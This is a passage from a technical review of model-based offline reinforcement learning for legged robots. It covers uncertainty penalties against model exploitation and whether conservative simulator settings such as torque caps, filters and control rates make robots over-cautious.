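The right side is the penalised return in the model. A policy then cannot gain by exploiting a wrong prediction, because the penalty is at least as large as the false gain.

The same condition limits how much the penalty can reduce real return. For any policy π, the learned policy's real return is at least η(π) − 2λ × E[u], where η(π) is π's real return and E[u] is the uncertainty π meets in the model. The policy that collected the data should meet little uncertainty, so the learned policy should do at least about as well as that policy.

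The weight λ in the proof is too large for practical use. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, λ is 99, so a distance of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues therefore treat λ as a setting to tune. They also replace the bound with an estimate. Each network in their ensemble predicts a standard deviation for its own output, and u is the largest of these. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee.

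MOPO still worked well when Yu and colleagues tested it on 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded motion from simulated robots. A random policy scores about 0 on this benchmark and an expert about 100. The team measured the scores in the original MuJoCo tasks, not in the learned model, so the comparison is a reference evaluation. MOPO averaged 36.7, and MBPO, the unpenalised method it builds on, averaged 23.5. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was a dataset of partly expert data from a one-legged hopper, on which MOPO scored 24 and MBPO 56.

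Policies trained with the penalty could still go beyond the recorded behaviour. MOPO used recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run to train a policy that jumps while running. The policy scored 4,017 on the jumping task, while MBPO scored 2,971 and the best recorded attempt would have scored 1,809.

### Halting instead of subtracting

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at about the same time, replaces the gradual penalty with a threshold. When the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the imagined robot enters a low-reward halt state that it cannot leave. With a threshold of 0.3 in the example above, the robot could step freely, but a leap would halt it.

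Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. At λ = 2, a leap loses 1 point, so it is worthwhile if it leads to more than 1 point of extra reward. A halt state removes all later reward. But a falsely predicted reward can outweigh a gradual penalty. If the networks wrongly predicted an average reward of 10 for the leap, with the same spread, a policy trained at λ = 2 would leap, while one trained with the threshold would not.

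Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) argue in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* that both approaches make policies too cautious. A penalty on u discourages an action when the networks disagree about the next state, even if the difference has no effect on later reward. For example, the networks may predict slightly different positions for a swinging arm, although the robot would walk equally well from each.

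Guo and colleagues' own method draws several candidate predictions at each step, ranks them by the value of the state they lead to, and continues from one near the bottom of the ranking. When the candidates have similar values, choosing a low-ranked one lowers the estimated value very little. The researchers report clearly better results than earlier methods on 9 of 18 benchmark datasets, without tuning the settings for each task.

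### Walking robots trained with the penalty

Li and colleagues applied the penalty to RWM, in a system now known as RWM-U. They gave the network five output heads that each predict the next state, and subtracted the heads' disagreement from the reward. They then trained ANYmal policies with different penalty weights and tested them outside the learned model.

With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 or less, the policies earned high imagined rewards but collided with things or failed to walk. At 2.0 or more, they stood still or made only small, ineffective movements. A weight of 1.0 produced working policies. Since only the weight changed, this is direct evidence that the penalty can prevent exploitation. But the range of workable weights is narrow, because policies failed through exploitation at 0.5 and through caution at 2.0, which is only four times higher.

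For the hardware test, an ANYmal D walked around a marked area for about an hour under an existing policy and recorded 180,000 transitions. Li and colleagues trained a policy on these recordings without a physics simulator. They show it walking on the robot in a video but give no success rate. The recordings contained no falls or collisions. They explain that the penalty takes advantage of this by keeping the policy close to the recorded walking, so the model has to be accurate only there.

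Dai and colleagues used the penalty to adapt an existing policy rather than to train a new one. Their robot, a 19 kg biped called TRON 1, had to carry 15 kg or walk on an oily surface, neither of which its original training covered. They adjusted a learned dynamics model to each condition with about 30 minutes of data, then fine-tuned the policy inside the model. The table shows success rates over 500 attempts in a physics simulator.

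| Penalty weight | Low friction | 15 kg payload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.6% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 60.4% | 83.4% |

The penalty helped much more on the slippery floor than under the load, and at ten times the chosen weight it did more harm than good in both conditions. Without the penalty, the policies still succeeded most of the time, unlike Li and colleagues' policies at low weights, probably because fine-tuning started from a policy that could already walk and made only limited changes to it.

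The penalty did not protect against errors that build up over time. When Dai and colleagues extended the imagined motion from 100 to 1,000 steps, success on the slippery floor fell from 93.6 to 12.6 per cent.

On the real robot, the adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oil, while the original policy failed every time. Neither this test nor the one on ANYmal included a policy trained without the penalty. The two tests show that complete systems with a penalty can work on hardware, but the evidence for the penalty itself comes from simulation.

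### An independent audit of the Robotic World Model

Singh's November 2026 audit examines RWM and the uncertainty estimate of RWM-U, starting from the code, the trained model and the 200 seconds of simulated walking that their developers released. It tests whether the disagreement reflects the true error and whether policies trained with the penalty can walk.

The disagreement was good at ranking cases by prediction error. After 100 imagined steps, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. Part of this correlation arises because error and disagreement both tend to grow during a rollout. When Singh compared predictions at the same depth and allowed for differences between rollouts, the correlation was 0.42.

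The disagreement was far too small to measure the size of the prediction errors. If it were an accurate standard deviation, about 68 per cent of outcomes would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. At step 100, only 4.6 per cent did. To cover 68 per cent, the disagreement would have to be multiplied by 6.6 at the first step, 31 at step 100 and 42 at step 368.

Singh argues that λ can make up for a constant shortfall but not for one that grows during the rollout. This objection to MOPO's proof is weaker than it looks, because the proof requires u to bound only the one-step error at each state the model visits, whereas the figure for step 100 measures the error accumulated over all 100 steps. The factor of 6.6 at the first step is closer to what the proof requires, and a larger λ could make up for it. But a bound has to hold for every state and action, not just 68 per cent of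 them. Singh also measured the errors along recorded walking, where a model should be most accurate, and an exploiting policy leaves that region.

Each of the five heads shares 89 per cent of its parameters with the others, which is one reason they agree too much. Five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, though still far too confident.

RWM's code also computes an uncertainty of the kind that MOPO uses, in which each head predicts its own standard deviation σ. RWM-U doesn't use it in the penalty, and the audit shows why it would have been useless there. During training, the code draws a random sample from each head's prediction and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. If the head predicts a mean of μ, the expected penalty is

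(μ − y)² + σ²

The head can always lower this by shrinking σ, however noisy the data are. In the released model, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the actual one-step prediction error. MOPO trains its networks by maximum likelihood, which penalises a σ that is too small or too large.

### Policies that stood still, fell or ended the episode

Singh then trained policies inside several versions of the simulator and tested them in a hand-built MuJoCo model of ANYmal. To check this test, Singh also ran the released walking policy, which fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

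Policies exploited the model most clearly in three rebuilt simulators, each of which had a single network and therefore no penalty. These policies earned imagined returns of 3.8 to 5.1 but fell in every test episode. A policy trained with the penalty in the released five-head model earned an imagined return of only 2.1 but fell in 10 per cent of episodes. The comparison does not isolate the penalty, because the rebuilt models learned from about 8,000 transitions, while RWM's developers report 6 million for theirs. In the main test, policies trained in the released model fell in 37 per cent of episodes.

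The recording contained no falls, so the rebuilt simulators had no example of one to learn from. Policies that fell every time in the physics test fell in at most 0.2 per cent of imagined episodes. The imagined motion was also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the released policy's motion.

Singh next rebuilt the simulator with five heads, so that the penalty could take effect, and trained two policies on the same small dataset. One stood still, and the other fell in every test episode. For the policy that fell, the simulator had predicted a fall by about step 17 of every imagined episode. Training had not found a way for this policy to avoid falling, even though the simulator no longer missed the falls.

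Singh then trained a new five-head simulator on more data, using 6 million MuJoCo transitions that included heavily disturbed and random motion. Over 2,000 policy updates, the average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to one. The policy had learned to end each episode immediately because the penalty for disagreement was larger than any reward it could get by walking.

While the released policy walked inside the released model, the heads disagreed by 0.46 on average. In the simulators that Singh trained from scratch, they disagreed by 1.08 to 2.04. If walking earns 0.8 points a step and λ is 1, each step in the released model is worth 0.34 points after the penalty. With a disagreement of 1.08, each step is worth −0.28 points, so the best policy stops at once.

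Singh attributes part of this failure to two mistakes in training the new simulator. The training gave too little weight to errors in quantities such as body tilt, and it made only one pass over about a tenth of the data. The result is therefore poor evidence about the effect of more data, but better evidence that a penalty weight tuned for one model can be badly wrong for another.

Small changes to a working model can have a similar effect. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model on MuJoCo data for 5 to 320 training steps. All 18 predicted the test physics better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. When the released policy walked, the heads disagreed more than before in every copy except those fine-tuned for only five steps on walking data, where they disagreed about as much as before.

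This disagreement had a correlation of about 0.8 with how well each simulator's policies walked. The penalty may have reduced the reward for walking too much in the copies that failed. Singh has not tested this explanation, and the disagreement may only reflect how much each copy differed from the original.

An engineer who already has a working policy can check for this problem before training a new one. If the working policy's average penalised reward inside the model is negative, the penalty weight is too high for that model, because a policy can do better by ending the episode.

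The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, all in simulation, and its physics model only approximates the one behind the recordings. Singh worked without a graphics processor, mostly on a 2017 laptop, and usually trained policies for 500 updates, while Li and colleagues list 2,500. Longer training might have fixed some of the policies, though probably not the one that ended its episodes, which got worse over 2,000 updates. The released model may also have trained on the recordings used to test its uncertainty. If so, the disagreement could be even less reliable on new data.

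### The case for leaving the penalty out

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Ni, Derman and colleagues question whether policies need a penalty at all. Their first argument is that a penalty rules out unfamiliar actions that may be better than the familiar ones.

They illustrate it with a choice between two slot machines. In the recordings, the first pays out half the time and the second is never played. With a large enough penalty, a policy always plays the first and wins about 50 times in 100 plays. A policy with memory and no penalty can try the second machine ten times and then keep to the better one. It wins about 90 times if the second machine pays out 90 per cent of the time, and about 46 times if it pays out 10 per cent of the time. Trying an unfamiliar action is much less attractive for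 a robot that might break when it falls.

Their second argument is that a penalty often treats a problem that comes from short rollouts. Many methods imagine only a few steps and then add a network's estimate of all later reward:

target = sum of the H imagined rewards + γᴴ × estimated value of the last state

Some states appear only at the end of these rollouts. No rollout continues from them, so nothing in training corrects their estimated values, and training steers the policy toward those with the largest overestimates. Ni and colleagues take this edge-of-reach argument from Sims and colleagues (2024) and extend it. The problem could arise even with a perfect dynamics model, so some of what looks like model exploitation may be an error in the value estimates.

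Longer rollouts reduce the weight of the estimate. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is 50 points too high adds 47.5 points to the target after 5 steps but only 3.8 after 256.

Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, therefore simulates long stretches of motion without an uncertainty penalty. It still stops a rollout when disagreement, now among 100 networks, exceeds a threshold, which by default is the highest value found in the recorded data. The algorithm then adds the estimated value of the last state, whereas MOReL would assign a low reward. On most tasks, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps. Lowering the threshold, so that rollouts stopped earlier, reduced the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 22.5.

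The table compares NEUBAY with the strongest cautious methods in the paper. The last two rows compare it with the strongest cautious methods that use a learned dynamics model.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY, no penalty | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL, robot hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL, four-legged robot in a maze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

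NEUBAY set the best score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. On average, it scored close to the best cautious method on the first benchmark and well below it in the maze. These results show that a policy can often do without a penalty, but they don't show that removing the penalty improves performance.

Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to their own algorithm and changed nothing else. They divided the disagreement by its average over the recorded data, so that a given weight means roughly the same in every model. A similar step might have prevented the mismatch in Singh's simulators. The average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks was 80.1 without a penalty and 80.4 with a weight of 0.2, but fell to 73.1 with a weight of 1 and 57.4 with a weight of 5.

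But the average hides large differences. Adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one hopper dataset and from 24.5 to 48.2 on another.

The type of data explains some of this variation. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets. On medium-quality datasets, it was among the best on 5 of 7 with moderately broad coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. Recordings from real robots are often narrow because engineers collect them with a policy that already works, as with the hour of walking data used for RWM-U's hardware test. The argument against the penalty is therefore weakest for the kind of data that robots usually provide.

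Long rollouts have not been enough on legged robots either. Li and colleagues used imagined rollouts of 100 steps, and their policies still exploited the model when the penalty was small. Dai and colleagues' results collapsed at 1,000 steps. Ni and colleagues stop a rollout when the disagreement becomes too large, but neither Li's group nor Dai's did this, so the approach has not yet been fairly tested on a robot.

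NEUBAY also needs tuning. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by the final policy's score in the true environment, which is common practice on these benchmarks. On a real robot, each comparison would require running a policy that might make the robot fall.

### Penalising uncertain values

MOBILE, an algorithm by Sun and colleagues, penalises uncertainty about future reward instead of uncertainty about the next state. It samples several possible next states, computes the value of each, and penalises the spread of those values. This answers much of Guo and colleagues' objection, because states that differ but are equally valuable add nothing to the penalty. In Ni and colleagues' comparison on D4RL's walking and running tasks, MOBILE scored 80.0 on average and MOPO 70.3, though the two algorithms differ in other ways.

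Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the guarantee behind uncertainty penalties. If the penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimated value, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. A larger penalty is more likely to meet this condition but allows a larger shortfall.

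Akgül and colleagues also found that sampling makes the penalty noisy, which slows learning. In a simple example, the estimate was still imprecise after 10,000 samples, while MOBILE uses ten. Their alternative approximates how the mean and variance of the next state change through each layer of the value network. This takes only two passes through the network. They report faster learning with about the same final performance.

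In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) apply a similar penalty when a robot plans its next actions with a learned model. They multiply the disagreement among several value networks by the average value, so the penalty scales with each task's rewards. They could then use a single weight of 0.01 for all 24 simulated tasks. However, their models keep learning from new attempts, which can correct bad predictions. This correction is impossible when a policy trains only on a fixed set of recordings.

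## Do conservative settings produce over-cautious robots?

Restrictive settings can make a robot move more slowly, jump less high or take longer to recover from a push, but only if the task needs something that the setting rules out. More accurate numerics don't rule anything out, and no published experiment appears to link them to over-caution. Some robots look over-cautious because they have failed to learn the task or are avoiding penalties in the reward. Looser physics settings may not help in those cases.

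### Lost ability or lost false reward

When a stricter setting lowers a policy's score in its own training simulation, the drop has two possible parts:

drop in training score = false reward removed + real ability lost

A policy's real ability is its score in a reference evaluation, and its false reward is its training score minus that reference score. The reference evaluation has to use the hardware's true limits. Testing the loosely and strictly trained policies at the lowered limits would hide any over-caution, because the loosely trained policy couldn't use torque that the real motors can deliver.

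The running speeds in this table are invented.

| Limits during training | Speed in own simulation | Speed in reference evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5.0 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
| Strict | 4.0 m/s | 3.9 m/s |
| True hardware limits | 4.5 m/s | 4.4 m/s |

The strict limits lower the simulated speed by 1.0 m/s. False speed falls by 1.3 m/s, from 1.4 to 0.1, and real speed rises by 0.3 m/s. If the loosely trained policy had instead reached 4.7 m/s in the reference evaluation, the training scores would have been the same, but only 0.2 m/s of the drop would have been false speed and the other 0.8 m/s would have been lost ability.

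The last row matters because a strictly trained policy can outperform a loosely trained one and still be over-cautious. Here the strictly trained policy is 0.5 m/s slower than one trained at the true limits.

Shin and colleagues made part of this comparison with Hound, their running quadruped. When they tested the policy trained without the motors' torque-speed curve in a simulation that imposed the curve, its reward dropped at speeds of about 4 m/s and above. They also measured how much reward each policy lost between simulation and the real robot. This loss stopped growing above 3.5 m/s for the policy trained with the curve, but kept growing for the other policy until the robot fell. Both policies had the same top speed in simulation, so the accurate limit removed false reward without making the robot slower. Shin and colleagues didn't train a policy with limits below the true ones, so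 the experiment can't show how much an extra margin would have hurt performance.

### How each setting could make a robot cautious

A torque margin reduces acceleration by more than its own percentage, because part of the force only holds the robot up. For a jump straight up with a constant push,

rise after take-off = push distance × (push force / weight − 1)

A jumping robot that pushes off with three times its weight over 0.2 m rises 0.4 m. With 20 per cent less force, it rises 0.28 m, or 30 per cent less.

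Assuming low friction in the simulator shortens a robot's strides. If the force on a foot points along the leg, the foot slips once the leg leans past the friction angle. A leg 0.5 m long can carry the body 0.62 m during one step at a friction coefficient of 0.8, but only 0.37 m at 0.4. At the same stepping rate, the robot walks 41 per cent slower. A policy trained at 0.4 might keep these short strides even on a floor with plenty of grip.

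Filters and slow control delay recovery. Yang and colleagues put the time available to prevent a fall at around 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. At 50 decisions a second, up to 20 ms can pass between a push and the policy's next decision, and a low-pass filter with a = 0.8 delays slowly changing commands by another 80 ms. The total of up to 100 ms is half of the shortest window. At 10 decisions a second, the wait can reach 100 ms and the same filter adds 400 ms, which together use up even the longest window. A policy can recover some of this time by exaggerating its commands.

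Some delay is compatible with agility. Gangapurwala and colleagues cite a total delay of about 58 ms between a 20 kg dog sensing a disturbance and its muscles reaching peak force.

### Jump height and top speed under torque limits

In *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning*, Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis (2025) capped the motor torque of their 14.5 kg quadruped, Jumper, at 18 newton-metres for safety, although the motors that extend its legs can peak at 24.8. A pre-programmed jump that used all the permitted torque reached 1.075 m. Simulations with the motors' full torque, stiffer controller gains and a looser command filter suggest a maximum of 1.42 m.

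The cap is 27 per cent below the peak torque, and the jump is 24 per cent lower. These heights appear to be measured from the ground to the body. The loss is 32 per cent when measured from the robot's normal standing height of 0.35 m. The torque cap may account for only some of this loss, because the gains and the filter changed too. The higher jump figure comes from simulation and could be too optimistic.

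The learned policy reached 1.01 m in a test with a target of 1.0 m, so falling 6 per cent short of the pre-programmed jump isn't evidence of caution. In simulation, with the same cap, the policy came within 10 cm of every target from 0.5 to 1.1 m and failed only towards 1.2 m, where the motors reached the cap. The cap therefore wouldn't limit a robot that only has to jump 0.8 m.

*Push the Limit* (2026), a project on humanoid sprinting, reports that at the highest speed tested on hardware, the robot's hip and knee joints used about 99 per cent of their permitted torque and its ankles about 90 per cent. It also reports that relaxing these limits in simulation raises the achievable speed. Setting the limits 10 or 20 per cent below their true values would therefore probably have made this robot slower.

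The real joints can't supply the torque needed for the extra speed in the relaxed simulation, so that speed isn't proof that conservative settings reduced the robot's ability. The project also needed an energy penalty to keep joint power within the motors' limits. At still higher speeds, the gait drifted towards a lowered body and exaggerated arm swings, which the paper describes as exploiting the hardware.

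### Recovery at different control rates

*Hold My Beer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk while keeping its hand steady enough to carry a full cup. One policy controls the arms and another controls the legs and waist, so the researchers could vary the two control rates separately. After a push, the hand took 0.60 seconds to recover with arm control at 33 Hz, 0.34 seconds at 50 Hz and 0.17 seconds at 100 Hz. Recovery took 17 to 20 decisions at every rate, so recovery time grew roughly in proportion to the time between decisions.

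The legs gave the opposite result. When the real robot had to stop suddenly, leg control at 100 Hz caused more oscillation than at 50 Hz, and some trials failed. The researchers suggest that the faster policy was more sensitive to sensor noise and delay. A 50 Hz limit on the whole body would therefore have helped the legs but slowed the arms' recovery.

A low control rate doesn't necessarily make a robot slower. Gangapurwala and colleagues compare the 1.5 m/s that ANYmal reached at 8 decisions a second with 1.2 m/s for an earlier, extremely robust controller on the same type of robot. But lowering the rate did impair recovery, which failed at 5 decisions a second. A leg swing lasts about 600 ms, so a policy at that rate sets only about three targets per swing.

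### Filters and wide parameter ranges

*Gait in Eight* (2025), which trains a quadruped to walk directly on hardware, compares three filter setups. Learning without a filter gave a high return, and a low-pass filter gave few falls. A One-Euro filter, which smooths slow signals strongly and fast ones lightly, came between the two. If these runs took place on the robot, the lower return with the low-pass filter reflects a loss of real ability, because hardware has no simulator errors to exploit. However, the falls happened during training, so they also reflect how aggressively the robot explored.

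Engineers often blame broad domain randomisation for cautious policies. *FADA* (2026) says that such randomisation often produces an overly conservative policy instead of one suited to the particular robot. Dai and colleagues describe policies that give up task performance to stay stable. The reasoning is that a policy that must cope with the weakest motors and the slipperiest floor will behave as if it always faced them.

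*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) provides a rare measurement. It trained humanoid policies with narrow, medium and wide ranges of simulator variation. The error in forward speed was 0.20 m/s with the medium range, 0.27 m/s with the wide one and 0.35 m/s with the narrow one, while sideways and turning errors hardly changed. The paper attributes the wide range's larger error to conservative behaviour, which is plausible, but the error doesn't show whether the robot was too slow or too fast. The narrow range was the least pessimistic of the three and had the largest error, so narrowing the medium range increased forward-speed error more than widening it did.

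### Robots that stand still

A robot that doesn't move looks like the extreme case of over-caution. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* gives the clearest example connected with a simulator setting. Its legged robots often stood still when the policy's decision rate was badly chosen.

The reward formula suggests that this was failed exploration. For a forward command that the robot follows without other errors, the tracking reward is

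exp(−5 × speed error / 1.48)

Two smaller terms, worth at most 0.1 each, reward smooth commands and low energy use. At a commanded speed of 1 m/s, a stationary robot earns 0.03 for tracking and at most 0.2 from the other terms, for a total of at most 0.23. A robot that walks smoothly at the right speed earns more than 1. So once a policy had learned to walk, this reward would not push it back toward standing still.

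The robot has trouble starting to walk because small, imperfect attempts at stepping can earn less than standing, although good walking earns far more. Moving at 0.1 m/s instead of standing raises the tracking reward by only 0.014, while changing the commands reduces the smoothness term. A clumsy step can also tip the robot over, which ends the episode. The paper likewise calls the stationary behaviour a poor local minimum.

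The wheeled robots support this explanation. They trained with the same reward formulation but could move forwards without first discovering how to step, and they learned at almost any decision rate. Domain randomisation can't be the cause, since none of these policies trained with it. Continuing to train a walking policy at one of the bad rates would test the explanation directly. If the policy kept walking, exploration would be the problem, but if it gradually stopped, the rate itself would be making walking unrewarding or impossible.

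Other robots stand still because the reward or the rules for ending an episode discourage movement. Hound sometimes stopped when the commanded speed was far above its current speed, because standing avoided a fall that would end the episode. Shin and colleagues fixed this by raising the command gradually over the first second. They also found that penalties on torque and joint speed made the robot stop following fast commands. They corrected this by increasing the weight of the speed reward during training, and neither fix involved loosening the motor limits.

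Smoothness rewards can have the same effect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, too large a weight on smooth motion could leave the two-legged robot standing when it should jump. The cup-carrying G1 also took sluggish, hesitant steps when a single policy controlled its whole body, but not when the arms and legs had separate policies. Both versions used the same randomisation, sensor noise and reward functions, so the simulator settings don't explain the hesitation. The researchers attribute it to excessive influence from the upper body. Idle policies under a large uncertainty penalty are a different case, because standing still earns them the most reward.

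### Why accuracy and restriction differ

Let P be the set of behaviours available to the robot and J the real return of each. A restriction leaves a smaller set, R, and

highest J in R ≤ highest J in P

The two sides are equal if the best real behaviour is still allowed. Otherwise, the difference between them is the ability lost. A shorter timestep or a better solver leaves P unchanged and only brings the simulated scores closer to J, so an algorithm that finds the highest-scoring behaviour should choose a better one.

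The available evidence mostly agrees with this. Jumper lost height when its torque cap was below what the motors could deliver, while Hound lost no speed when its limit matched the real motors. Tsounis and colleagues retrained a small two-legged robot with a more exact contact solver, and it performed about as well as it had with the original controllers. But these experiments changed motor limits or the whole physics engine. No published experiment appears to vary only the timestep or the number of solver iterations and then measure speed, jump height or push recovery in a common test.

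The argument also depends on training finding the best behaviour, which accurate physics can prevent. The parkour robots never learned to climb when their obstacles were solid from the start. Solid obstacles are more realistic than penetrable ones and still allowed climbing, but they made it harder to discover.

Restrictions often don't reduce performance. One way to check is to record how often the policy reaches each limit. If the knees never use more than 70 per cent of the permitted torque, raising the limit won't improve the current gait, although it might make a different gait possible. If they use 99 per cent, as in the sprinting humanoid, the limit probably determines the top speed.

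### Changing the limits during training

If a low limit keeps the robot from discovering a behaviour, training can begin with a higher one, as *Learning to Locomote* suggests for torque. Strong motors help a simulated character find a workable gait, and weaker ones then make the gait more natural. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a humanoid starts with ten times the hardware's torque, which lets it explore many ways of getting up. The limit then falls gradually to the hardware value, and the permitted joint range shrinks to 90 per cent.

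Starting training with a high torque limit and lowering it later mainly helps exploration. The final limit still determines how hard the robot can push, so starting at ten times the hardware's torque would not compensate for ending at 80 per cent of it.

*Catch It All!* (2026) instead loosens its torque limits during training. It trains a G1 with a dexterous hand to catch thrown objects, and some of the arm's joints have limits as low as 5 newton-metres. Torques are clipped at the nominal limits at first, and the clip then rises to twice those limits. Meanwhile, penalties on arm and hand motion grow to 20 times their starting weight. The paper reports better catching and lower mechanical power in the joints.

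Allowing more torque in simulation can teach a policy to use less effort. If the simulator clips torque at 5 newton-metres, commands for 5 and 10 newton-metres have the same effect, and a penalty on the applied torque is the same for both. If the limit is raised to 10, the larger command produces more torque and a larger penalty, so the policy can learn to avoid it. However, the policy finishes training in a simulation that still allows twice the nominal torque, so it may depend on the excess. Testing it at the nominal limits would show whether it does.

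### Limits that depend on the situation

A limit can also apply only where it is needed. The torque-speed curve does this for motors by leaving full torque available at low speed. Olsen and colleagues' command filter for Jumper does something similar for joint positions. It uses each joint's position and speed to estimate how soon the joint will reach its limit, and tightens the restriction gradually as that moment approaches, so the policy can use nearly full torque over most of the range. Keeping every target inside the permitted range would have required very stiff controller gains to produce enough torque for a jump.

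The One-Euro filter applies the same idea to smoothing. Its cut-off frequency rises with the speed of the signal, so it suppresses small vibrations but delays fast corrective movements less than an ordinary low-pass filter would. It would also let fast exploits through more easily. The G1's separate control rates are another example. Decisions are slower for the legs, where ground contact is hard to simulate, and faster for the arms.

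### Giving the policy its limits as an input

A policy has to be cautious about a limit it can't observe. Suppose a robot's motors deliver from 100 down to 60 per cent of their rated torque as the battery drains. If full torque gives a push of three times the robot's weight over 0.2 m, the robot can rise 0.4 m with a full battery and 0.16 m with a weak one. A policy that can't observe the battery's state can rely on only 0.16 m. If training varies the torque limit and includes its current value among the policy's observations, the policy can learn to jump higher when more torque is available.

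No published comparison appears to test this for torque limits, but related methods exist for other properties of the robot. In simulation, Dai and colleagues train one version of their policy with access to information such as the extra mass on the body and the properties of the feet. A second version learns to infer similar information from recent sensor readings, which the real robot also has.

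In the ANYmal experiments, adding a history of recent joint states alone raised the 200 Hz policy's success rate on simulated stairs by 36 percentage points. Randomising the dynamics raised it by only 7, with or without the joint states. These results measure success rather than speed, but they suggest that information about how the robot is responding can help more than varying the simulated physics.

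Training on more varied tasks can also make a policy robust without making the simulated physics more pessimistic. The researchers who trained Cassie, the jumping two-legged robot, pushed it forwards while it stood. Under policies trained only to stand, the robot lost its balance once it leaned too far, even if training had included pushes. Under a policy also trained to walk, it took a few steps and returned to standing, although that policy's training had included no pushes while standing.
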